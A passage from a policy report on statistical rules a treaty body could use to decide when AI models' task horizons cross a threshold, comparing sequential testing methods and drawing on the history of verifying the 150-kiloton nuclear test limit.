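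Both are less strict than they would be for five unrelated tests, because each look includes the data from the one before and the overlap is known. Results from different models do not overlap this way, so alpha-spending suits repeated looks at one model's evaluation. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 models that process images and text. They discarded any model that was clearly below 60 points and stopped testing the others once the score was known to within two points. This took 30% of the full set of test questions, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold.

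### Wald's sequential test

Alpha-spending usually needs a maximum sample size. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does not. The body names a second horizon that it particularly wants to catch, say 2T, along with a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β. After each result it adds

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\sigma^2}\left(\ln\frac{\hat{H}}{T}-\frac{\ln 2}{2}\right)$$

to a running total. This is the logarithm of Neyman and Pearson's likelihood ratio, with 2T as the longer horizon. The body declares a crossing when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], rules "not crossed" when it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], and otherwise tests again. The two error rates then stay close to α and β, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average when the true horizon is exactly T or 2T.

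With α at 2.5% and β at 10%, the limits are 3.58 and −2.28. In the running example, an estimate of 16 hours adds 1.92 to the total and an estimate of eight hours subtracts 1.92. Wald's approximation gives an average of 1.6 tests for a 16-hour model and 1.1 for an eight-hour one, but the real averages are somewhat higher because totals usually overshoot the limits. A fixed-size design would need three tests.

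*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used Wald's test to check whether an update had made an AI agent worse. A fixed design takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate, and sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. The framework also returns a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs. A treaty body would need this verdict if it ran out of money or tasks while the test statistic was still between the two limits.

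The test assumes that every result measures the same horizon. It works for several independent evaluations of one model, each with its own tasks, but fails badly for a series of improving models. An estimate of four hours for an early model subtracts 5.8 from the total. If the body kept adding results to the same total, it would need five later estimates of 16 hours each to reach the upper limit. By then, the evidence about the early model would be about a year out of date.

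### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories solve this problem with the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which discards old evidence that nothing is wrong. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes its main use as detecting a gradual shift or trend, which is closer to what a rising frontier looks like. The body expresses each estimate as a number of standard errors above T, z = ln(Ĥ/T)/σ, and updates a total

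$$C_n=\max(0,\;C_{n-1}+z_n-k)$$

It declares a crossing when C exceeds a limit h. The reference value k should be half the shift the body most wants to detect. In the running example, a doubling from T to 2T is a shift of 1.96 standard errors, so k is about 1.

A chart controls the average number of tests between false alarms. It does not cap the chance of ever raising one, because a false alarm is certain if testing continues long enough. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) tabulates the limits and gives an approximation for the detection delay. The third column below comes from that approximation. The last column is for a rule that judges every result separately and has the same average gap between false alarms.

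| Average tests between false alarms | Limit h | Tests to detect 12-hour models, chart | Tests to detect 12-hour models, separate rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1.87 | 7 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2.67 | 10 | 39 |

These gaps are for models whose horizon is exactly T. METR added seven new models to its chart between January and early May 2026, or about 20 a year. At that rate, 50 tests would take two and a half years and 1,000 would take 50 years.

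The next table applies the chart, with a limit of 1.18, to invented estimates for five successive models. The threshold is eight hours, each interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and a new model arrives every 2.5 months.

| Model | Month | ln(Ĥ/T), invented | Estimate | z | Chart total | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.35 | 5.6 h | −0.99 | 0 | 2.8 h |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.49 | 13.1 h | 1.39 | 0.39 | 6.5 h |
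| 3 | 5 | 0.66 | 15.5 h | 1.87 | 1.25 | 7.7 h |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.05 | 22.9 h | 2.97 | 3.22 | 11.4 h |
| 5 | 10 | 1.60 | 39.6 h | 4.52 | 6.75 | 19.8 h |

Model 1 would take the total to −1.99, so the total resets to zero. Model 2 adds 0.39 and model 3 adds 0.87, which brings the total to 1.25 and triggers a ruling in month 5. The lower end of the interval does not reach eight hours until model 4, so declaring the crossing under the lower-end rule takes 2.5 months longer.

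Different numbers would favour the lower-end rule. If model 2 had tested at 16.5 hours, that rule would have declared a crossing in month 2.5, when the chart total was only 1.05. The chart and the lower-end rule perform about equally when horizons grow at the current pace, because each new model is so much stronger than the last that one result supplies most of the evidence. If the true crossing falls midway between models 1 and 2 and the errors are independent, the chart has a 54% chance of declaring a crossing by model 3, and the lower-end rule has a 58% chance. The chart is worth its added complexity if progress slows, if developers keep their models' horizons a little above T, or if the parties require false alarms to be very rare.

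Correlated errors make false alarms much more frequent. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 tests gives one every 38 when each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The standard remedy is to model the correlation and chart what remains, but this cannot remove a constant error shared by all the estimates, which looks exactly like a crossing. If the suite makes every estimate 30% too high, the chart in the worked example would give a false alarm about every nine tests instead of every 50.

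### Confidence sequences

An evaluator who keeps testing and recalculates an ordinary interval after each result will eventually get one that excludes the true value. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) calls this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A confidence sequence prevents this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines one as a series of intervals that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, and the latest interval is still valid.

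The stopping rule is simply to end testing when the interval lies entirely above or below T. Allowing for early stopping makes the interval wider. In the running example, the simplest formula in Howard and colleagues gives an interval reaching a factor of 3.1 each way after one test of a model and 1.8 after five independent tests, compared with 2.0 and 1.4 for ordinary intervals. More refined versions reduce the extra width, but some remains even when the body doesn't stop early.

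A body could also apply this rule directly to tasks of length T, since a model has crossed the threshold when it succeeds on at least half of them. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stopping rule of this form for the rate at which a model makes things up. Suppose a model keeps passing 60% of eight-hour tasks, which on a typical success curve corresponds to a horizon of about 13 hours. Under the paper's formula, the body would need about 300 independent tasks to conclude that the model's success rate is above 50%. METR's second suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

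Many recent confidence sequences rest on e-values. An e-value is the payoff from a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of a payoff of 40 dollars or more is at most 2.5%. Suppose the hypothesis is that no model has a horizon above T, and the body bets on a horizon of 2T. An estimate of 16 hours pays 6.8 dollars. If the body then bets those winnings on a second model, which also tests at 16 hours with an independent error, it ends up with 47 dollars, enough for a ruling.

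When results share error, their e-values can't validly be multiplied together, because an error that inflates the first may also inflate the second. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that averaging e-values remains valid however they depend on each other. But the average of two e-values of 6.8 is still 6.8, and adding more 16-hour results would not raise it.

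In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) bet against two opposed hypotheses at once: that an AI system has no serious weakness, and that the auditor's strategy will find one. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. A treaty body could likewise bet against both "crossed" and "not crossed", and rule once either bet has won enough. Like Wald's test, the bets and intervals work best on one model. A sequence built from successive models would estimate their average horizon so far, which lags behind a rising frontier.

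### How much testing early stopping would save

AI evaluators are interested in these methods mainly as a way to cut costs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Across nine trial evaluations, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have removed 57 to 97% of the planned attempts and changed no overall score by more than 2.2 percentage points. The tool requires five times the usual precision when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so that it does not stop just before a rare success.

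*CELEUS* (2026) needed 54 to 62% fewer graded answers than earlier methods because it chose the most informative questions. Its intervals stay valid under repeated checking. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to pick questions for a new model, but found that picking at random sometimes worked better.

Savings of this kind would do little for task horizons. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. Most of the one to two weeks is spent setting up access, fixing broken tasks and reviewing suspicious runs. Running fewer attempts also wouldn't fix the shortage of tasks. *CELEUS* distinguishes the error that comes from testing only part of a pool of questions from the error that comes from the pool itself being a sample. The second error remains even if the body tests every task. With 2.5%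 of the error allowance set aside for it, the paper's formula leaves the average success rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points each way for a pool of 228 tasks, and by 27 points for the 31 longest tasks alone.

### Models the body never sees

All these guarantees apply only to decisions based on results the body has recorded, so they do not account for results that only the developer has seen. If a developer privately tests four versions with the same true horizon and independent errors, and submits the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be too low by a factor of about 1.4, and no choice of boundary corrects for this.

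The evaluator can be selective too. METR prioritizes models whose results will inform an assessment of risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. This is reasonable for a research group with limited staff, but the chart's average of 50 tests between false alarms would then depend on which models METR chose to test. An agreement could require developers to register each model before training ends, and could count a withdrawn submission as a test.

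### Changing the suite between tests

At the current pace, any task suite that works will need replacing within a year or two. When METR moved to its second suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimates for all five 2025 models with listed estimates on both suites rose by between 7% and 55%, with an average rise of about 23%. If a body had entered the new estimates into the chart from the worked example without adjustment, the average gap between false alarms would have shrunk from 50 tests to about 12, although no model had changed.

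New software can also shift results. At the same time, METR changed the system that runs its tests, and it compared the old and new systems on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are partly due to chance, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the software.

Before using a new suite for rulings, the body would have to re-estimate several things:

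- The horizons of recent models near T, on both suites, to find the average shift. Five models are too few. Treating METR's five as independent, the shift could be anywhere from 2% to 48%.
- The log error σ, which sets every cutoff and the units of the chart. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure from the lower end of the interval fell by about a third.
- The share of error common to old and new results. METR kept 102 tasks unchanged, updated 53 and added 73, so the two suites are neither independent nor the same.
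- The doubling time, which determines what a delay costs. For models since 2023, METR's figure fell from 165 days to 131.

The body should not renew the error allowance when it adopts a new suite. If it has used half of its 2.5% on the old suite, only half remains, because the earlier tests already had a chance of causing a false alarm. If each new suite renewed the allowance, anyone who wanted a halt could keep asking for new suites until one triggered it.

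The running total is harder to deal with. If the old models are still available, the body can re-estimate their horizons and recalculate the total. Otherwise, it has to convert the old results using an uncertain average shift or restart from zero. In the worked example, restarting between models 2 and 3 would remove the 0.39 from model 2, leaving a total of 0.87 after model 3. That is below the limit, so the body would not declare the crossing under the chart until month 7.5, the same date as under the lower-end rule.

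## How the 150-kiloton nuclear test limit was judged from uncertain yields

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, and 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, and officials usually described the estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. The treaty set up no independent body to rule on the estimates, so each government judged the other's tests.

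The limit was based more on politics than on measurement. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on at least that much. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, but 150 interfered least with the US weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they observed the limit from 1976. Between then and December 1990, when the treaty entered into force, they carried out about 500 tests.

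### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists begin with P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior and usually arrive first. They measure the size of these waves at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude, m_b, on a logarithmic scale. To turn the magnitude into a yield, they need explosions whose yields they already know. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the US test site in Nevada:

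$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,m_b - 4.95$$

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. An error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a third.

Magnitude estimates differ between stations, partly because the rock under some of them amplifies the waves. Averaging removes much of this random error. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports the accuracy achieved in Nevada, where American scientists knew the true yields. P waves alone gave yield estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.45, and combining them with two other seismic measures reduced the factor to 1.33.

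The bias was a bigger problem. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits them well, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude there. American seismologists had seen the effect with Longshot, an 80-kiloton device that the United States exploded in Alaska in 1965. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

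To correct for the difference, analysts subtract a bias, b, from the magnitude before applying the formula:

$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,(m_b - b) - 4.95$$

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.0. The table shows how the estimated yield depends on b.

| Bias correction | Where the value comes from | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats Semipalatinsk as if it were Nevada | 355 kt |
| 0.2 | US government's choice in 1977 | 200 kt |
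| 0.35 | Used in estimates published by the Office of Technology Assessment | 130 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Semipalatinsk | 97 kt |

Raising the correction from 0.2 to 0.35 moves the test's estimated yield from well above the limit to below it, using the same recordings. The difference between corrections of 0.2 and 0.45 alone changes the estimate by a factor of two, as much as the whole uncertainty that officials usually quoted.

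### A cautious correction

Seismologists could measure the bias without visiting the Soviet site. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock below Nevada, so they should give about the same yield for the same explosion anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times higher than Rayleigh waves did. A separate method, based on P-wave arrival times, also pointed to a bias of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

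Rayleigh waves can also be unreliable, because an explosion can distort them by releasing stress already stored in the surrounding rock. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University dealt with this in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) by choosing tests that had released little stress. They used the surface-wave yields of those tests to calibrate the P waves, and confirmed that the bias was large.

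The US government was slow to accept this. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields far above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

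This built a margin into the estimate, where few people would notice it. If the true bias was 0.4 and the correction was 0.2, estimates would typically have been about 1.8 times the true yield. A 150-kiloton test would have come out at about 267 kilotons, and an 84-kiloton test would have appeared to be at the limit. The margin was meant to avoid missing violations, but it inflated the estimates used as evidence of them. The panel could have reported its best estimate and left the government to decide how much margin to add.

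### The charge of "likely" violations

During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment examined two arguments for this charge. The first was that some Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. This argument depends entirely on the bias correction. The second was that the largest explosions near Semipalatinsk had become much larger about two years after the treaty was due to take effect, as if the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then abandoned it.

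The growth had other possible explanations. A similar pattern had appeared at the site before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. In 1987 it offered to let American scientists calibrate the site, which would also have made yield estimates for its past tests more accurate. A country that had cheated would have had good reason not to offer this, though the offer is evidence about motives rather than yields.

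In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency, William Burns, gave Congress a different reason for the finding. He said the United States called violations likely because it could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. As a precautionary rule, this resembles the upper-end rule, under which the accused side has to rule out a crossing. But "likely" normally means a probability above 50%, and being unable to rule out violations does not make them that probable.

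The administration also argued that illegal tests had become more useful militarily. Officials under Nixon and Ford had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates because they expected to detect any sustained programme of illegal tests and thought a single test would bring little military advantage. By 1987 the Defense Department argued that even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be useful, because most Soviet long-range missile warheads now had yields in the 500-kiloton range, smaller than those of 1974. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the administration refused to ratify the treaty unless the Soviet Union agreed to better verification.

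### What a factor of two means

In 1987, a Defense Department official told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. This wording made a yield of 300 sound probable, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the 95% applies to the whole range from 75 to 300. If the true yield is 150 kilotons, more than half of all estimates fall between 118 and 190, and only 2.5% are above 300.

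By the same arithmetic, a country that cheated with a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of the yield being estimated at 150 or below, and an equal chance of it being estimated above 600. The office calculated that the chance of two such tests both appearing legal is about 1 in 1,600, and of three about 1 in 64,000.

Those last two figures are based on the assumption that each test has an independent error. But the office attributed most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to the bias at an uncalibrated site, which affects every test there in the same way. If 80% of the error variance were shared, three 300-kiloton tests would all appear legal about once in 140 attempts. That is still unlikely, but it is hundreds of times more likely than one in 64,000.

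The office's broader argument still holds after this correction. A country can't plan around random error because it doesn't know in advance which way the error will go. It could exploit a bias, but only if it knew that the bias made its tests look smaller. Calibrating the site would remove most of that opportunity.

False accusations were much more likely than successful deception. The office calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. It compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, a violation would be considered likely only if the estimate reached about 180 to 190 kilotons.

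Whether that margin is wide enough depends on how accurate the measurement is. Police can use a small margin because their radar is accurate. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a test at exactly 150 kilotons would be measured at above 185 kilotons about 28% of the time. With the factor of 1.3 that the office expected from a calibrated site, this would happen about 6% of the time.

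### Judging the tests as a series

Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about as many American tests also appeared to break the limit when analysts applied the same method to them. This comparison was a useful check because the US government knew the yields of its own tests. The 10 Soviet estimates were therefore not proof of cheating, since the same standard would also have implicated the United States.

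Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined the whole distribution of yield estimates for Soviet tests. If a country tests freely, its largest explosions can be of almost any size, but if it observes a limit, the highest estimates bunch near that limit and exceed it only through random error. The laboratory concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

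The bunching is good evidence that a limit existed, but weaker evidence of where it was. A bias in the yield estimates shifts the whole bunch without changing its shape, so a country that secretly stopped at 250 kilotons would produce a similar pattern. Locating the limit still required correcting for that bias accurately.

The office published estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests near Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, with a bias correction of 0.35. Surface-wave measurements were available for only two of the tests, so the other four estimates are the same in both columns.

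| Date of test | P waves only | P waves and surface waves |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 kt | 149 kt |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 kt | 150 kt |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 kt | 161 kt |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 kt | 158 kt |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 kt | 140 kt |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 kt | 140 kt |
| Average | 153 kt | 150 kt |

Tests picked for their high estimates tend to be overestimated, so the true average was probably slightly lower. But with a correction of 0.2 and the slope of the Nevada formula, the P-wave average would have been about 235 kilotons.

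The government's critics disagreed on some numbers. Evernden and Marsh used their own formula and a bias correction of 0.45 to estimate the yields of five large Soviet tests at about 155 to 195 kilotons, with an average of about 175. They estimated the random error in each at only about 10 kilotons, so chance alone would not easily explain why the estimates exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. They suggested that the bias might be larger than 0.45, that the rock might differ, or that the formula might be slightly off, and did not regard the figures as proof of cheating.

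Later evidence supports a larger bias. In 1992 Sykes recalibrated the relation for Semipalatinsk, using explosions of announced yield in various parts of the world and adjusting their magnitudes to the Soviet site:

$$m_b = 4.48 + 0.79 \log_{10} Y$$

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, which this formula converts to 150 kilotons. To give the same yield, Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula would need a bias correction of about 0.5, more than twice the government's figure. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, a 2020 conference paper, also reports a close fit between magnitudes and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

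The 2020 comparison relies on the accused country's own figures. Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that nobody yet knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and that it is unclear how often American tests accidentally did so.

### The allowance for slight breaches

Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They did not define "slight" numerically. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

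This allowance was for real breaches, meaning tests whose true yield was above 150 kilotons, whatever seismologists estimated. An outside observer who sees an estimate of 155 kilotons can't tell whether the test really broke the limit or was a 145-kiloton test measured too high, so in practice the allowance would help to absorb both. Of the six tests in the table, the combined estimates put only those of December 1981 and July 1982 above 150 kilotons. Even if both excesses were real, there was only one a year, and the allowance could have covered them if the governments agreed that 161 kilotons was a slight and unintended excess.

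The allowance could not settle the larger dispute, because 235 kilotons is more than slightly above the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that a government might exploit the allowance by risking one or two tests slightly above the limit and blaming faulty predictions if anyone noticed. It advised negotiators not to set a limit where a small excess would be especially valuable.

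### Calibration and the Joint Verification Experiment

To correct the bias, the original treaty required each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only once the treaty was ratified. American senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. The countries did not exchange the data, which would have improved the measurements, until June 1988.

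President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts can calculate the yield from that speed because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave.

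The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could match this accuracy at a calibrated site. CORRTEX estimates also depend on assumptions about the rock and the equipment. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

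The government's standard for adequate verification changed with the technology. In 1974 officials accepted a factor of two, but once CORRTEX was available they called for 1.3. The office noted that many people thought officials had chosen the new figure because CORRTEX could meet it. Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that the administration used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, wrote in 1988 that some people in government welcomed CORRTEX's limits because time spent on it would slow progress towards a ban.

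In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to press reports, CORRTEX measurements of the American explosion were about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials said the test had complied, and 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. Under a best-estimate rule, though, the CORRTEX measurements would have meant that the United States, which preferred that method, had broken the treaty.

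American and Soviet seismologists also recorded the Soviet explosion at four stations within 750 kilometres. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated its yield at 118 kilotons from waves that travel through the Earth's crust. Yields estimated from Norwegian recordings of similar waves from four earlier Soviet tests were within a factor of 1.3 of those published in a Soviet journal, which further supported seismic methods.

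A new protocol in 1990 required advance notice of every test, allowed the other side to measure the yield of tests above 50 kilotons on site, and allowed inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. Each country could also use three seismic stations on the other's territory for specified tests. The US Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test. According to Ifft, Soviet teams monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992, but the United States never monitored a Soviet test under the protocol.

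The Bush administration had already softened the accusation in its February 1990 report to Congress, dropping "likely violation" and writing only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Better calibration data probably contributed, but the Cold War was also ending, so the change cannot be attributed to calibration alone.

### How far the comparison goes

A treaty body for AI could avoid the circular problem of 1974 by calibrating its test before the agreement depends on it. Developers could hand over reference models and evaluation records when they sign, instead of waiting for ratification. The body should also be wary of repeating the problem with the Nevada formula. If it fits a shared success curve to models from a few companies, the curve may be wrong for a model that another company or country trained differently.

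Calibration is less useful for task horizons, because there is no equivalent of a bomb with a known yield. Radiochemists can determine a bomb's yield to within about 10% by analysing the debris. P waves and surface waves come from the same release of energy, so when they gave different yields for Soviet tests, seismologists knew that at least one estimate was wrong. Two task suites can give different horizons for the same model and both be right, so the parties have to make a partly political choice about which tasks count.

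A country also chose the yield of each test, so if it worried about exceeding 150 kilotons, it could design a device for 120. But a developer has to forecast a model's horizon before training and learns only later how accurate the forecast was. If forecasts are accurate to within a factor of two, a developer that wants a 90% chance of staying below an eight-hour threshold has to aim for about five hours. Unintended crossings would therefore be common, and it would be a mistake to treat each one as cheating.

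That makes an allowance for slight breaches attractive, but the nuclear treaty's version would not transfer well to AI. A bomb test is over in an instant and a slight excess does not make the next test larger, whereas a model can still be run and copied, and its successor will probably be stronger. At the current task-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months, a model 10% above the threshold could be followed a year later by one at 11 times the threshold. A treaty body could excuse an honest mistake in forecasting without allowing the developer to build on the resulting model.

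The argument that random error deters cheating is also weaker for AI. A government could not know before a nuclear test how foreign seismologists would estimate its yield, whereas an AI developer can test several versions of a model privately and submit the one that scored low. Using new, secret tasks for each official test would restore some of that uncertainty.

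## Rulings in stages: warning, provisional finding and confirmation

A treaty body can apply the upper-end, best-estimate and lower-end rules together and attach different duties to each, which gives it options between halting all frontier training and doing nothing. The table gives one possible protocol, in which the body keeps a reserve of unused tasks so it can retest a model before a full halt.

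| Stage | Trigger | Duties | Deadline | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Upper end at or above T | The developer reports its planned training runs; the body prepares reserve tasks with lengths near T | Reserve tasks ready in eight weeks | A later test puts the upper end below T |
| Provisional finding | Best estimate at or above T | The developer keeps the model unchanged and secure, does not publish its weights and starts no larger training run | Retest within six weeks | The combined best estimate falls below T |
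| Confirmation | Lower end of the combined interval at or above T, or a panel ruling | All developers halt frontier training | Review every six months | A correction brings the combined estimate below T |

If the combined estimate is at or above T but the lower end is still below T, an expert panel has two more weeks to choose between a halt and a return to the warning stage.

Stages help because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Asking a developer for its training plans does little harm, so even a small probability of a crossing justifies it. A worldwide halt needs much stronger evidence. The lower-end rule is hard to defend on its own, but it makes more sense after a provisional finding, because the developer has already stopped scaling up and a few more weeks of doubt do less harm.

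The provisional duties should be reversible. A developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that define it) once they are public. The ban on publishing weights therefore has to start before anyone has proved a crossing, while any order to delete a model should wait for confirmation.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets stricter rules for larger training runs. Developers may carry out runs below 10²² operations freely, need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and may not carry out anything larger. A provisional finding could similarly require approval for runs that previously needed none.

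### What a retest can add

Running the same tasks again would confirm very little, because the new estimate would share the largest source of error, the choice of tasks. When METR changed its testing software, it ran o3 on the second suite under both systems and got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes, even though both intervals ran from a little over 70 minutes to about 200.

New tasks are most informative when their length is close to the model's horizon, where success and failure are equally likely. If the results follow the logistic curve with slope β, the number of new tasks needed to reduce the log error from σ_old to σ_new is about

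$$n = \frac{4}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}\right)$$

This counts each task as a single pass or fail, because a model's attempts at the same task usually have the same result. The next table assumes a β of 0.86, a first interval that extends a factor of two in each direction, and three people timed on each eight-hour task.

| Interval after the retest reaches a factor of | New tasks | Hours of human work |
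|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 23 | about 550 |
| 1.5 | 83 | about 2,000 |
| 1.25 | 374 | about 9,000 |

Narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.5 would take fewer hours than the human attempts in METR's original study. The hours required rise quickly if the interval is narrowed further.

METR's January 2026 expansion, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, provides a rough check. If the log error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, it should have fallen by about a third. For Claude Opus 4.5, the log error fell by 35% measured from the lower end of the interval and by 44% measured from the upper end, which went from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR also added shorter tasks and revised others, so the additional long tasks may not explain the whole improvement. By the same square-root rule, reducing the error for Opus 4.5 to a factor of 1.5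 would take another 44 to 97 long tasks, which is consistent with the 83 in the table.

These calculations assume that the new tasks have independent errors, so the body should have a different organisation build the reserve with different contractors.

The evaluator also has to start building the reserve at the warning stage, because writing 83 tasks and timing people on them takes much longer than the evaluation itself. The tested model's horizon stays the same during a retest if the developer hands over a fixed copy and the evaluator uses the same scaffold. The frontier, however, rises by about 9% in two weeks and 30% in six weeks at the current doubling time. A provisional finding that binds only one company therefore gives its rivals a 30% lead if the retest takes the full six weeks.

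The next table shows how often each outcome occurs with an eight-hour threshold and a retest that narrows the interval to a factor of 1.5.

| True horizon | No provisional finding | Cleared by the retest | Sent to the panel | Confirmed by the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h | 79% | 16% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Just under 8 h | 50% | 15% | 33% | 2% |
| 12 h | 13% | 1% | 38% | 48% |
| 16 h | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 7% | 90% |

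A single test under the lower-end rule would detect the 12-hour model 21% of the time and the 16-hour model 50% of the time. The retest raises these rates to 48% and 90% without raising the 2.5% cap on false alarms. But panel rulings could add false alarms. If the panel always followed the best estimate, a model just below the threshold would face a halt about 35% of the time.

### Leaving time before the next test

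An upper-end warning allows for measurement error but not for progress before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, addresses both. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to such a level, and sets lower "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment.

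A treaty body could calculate this buffer. With Δ as the time until the next test and D as the doubling time, it would issue a warning when

$$\text{upper end} \times 2^{\Delta/D} \ge T$$

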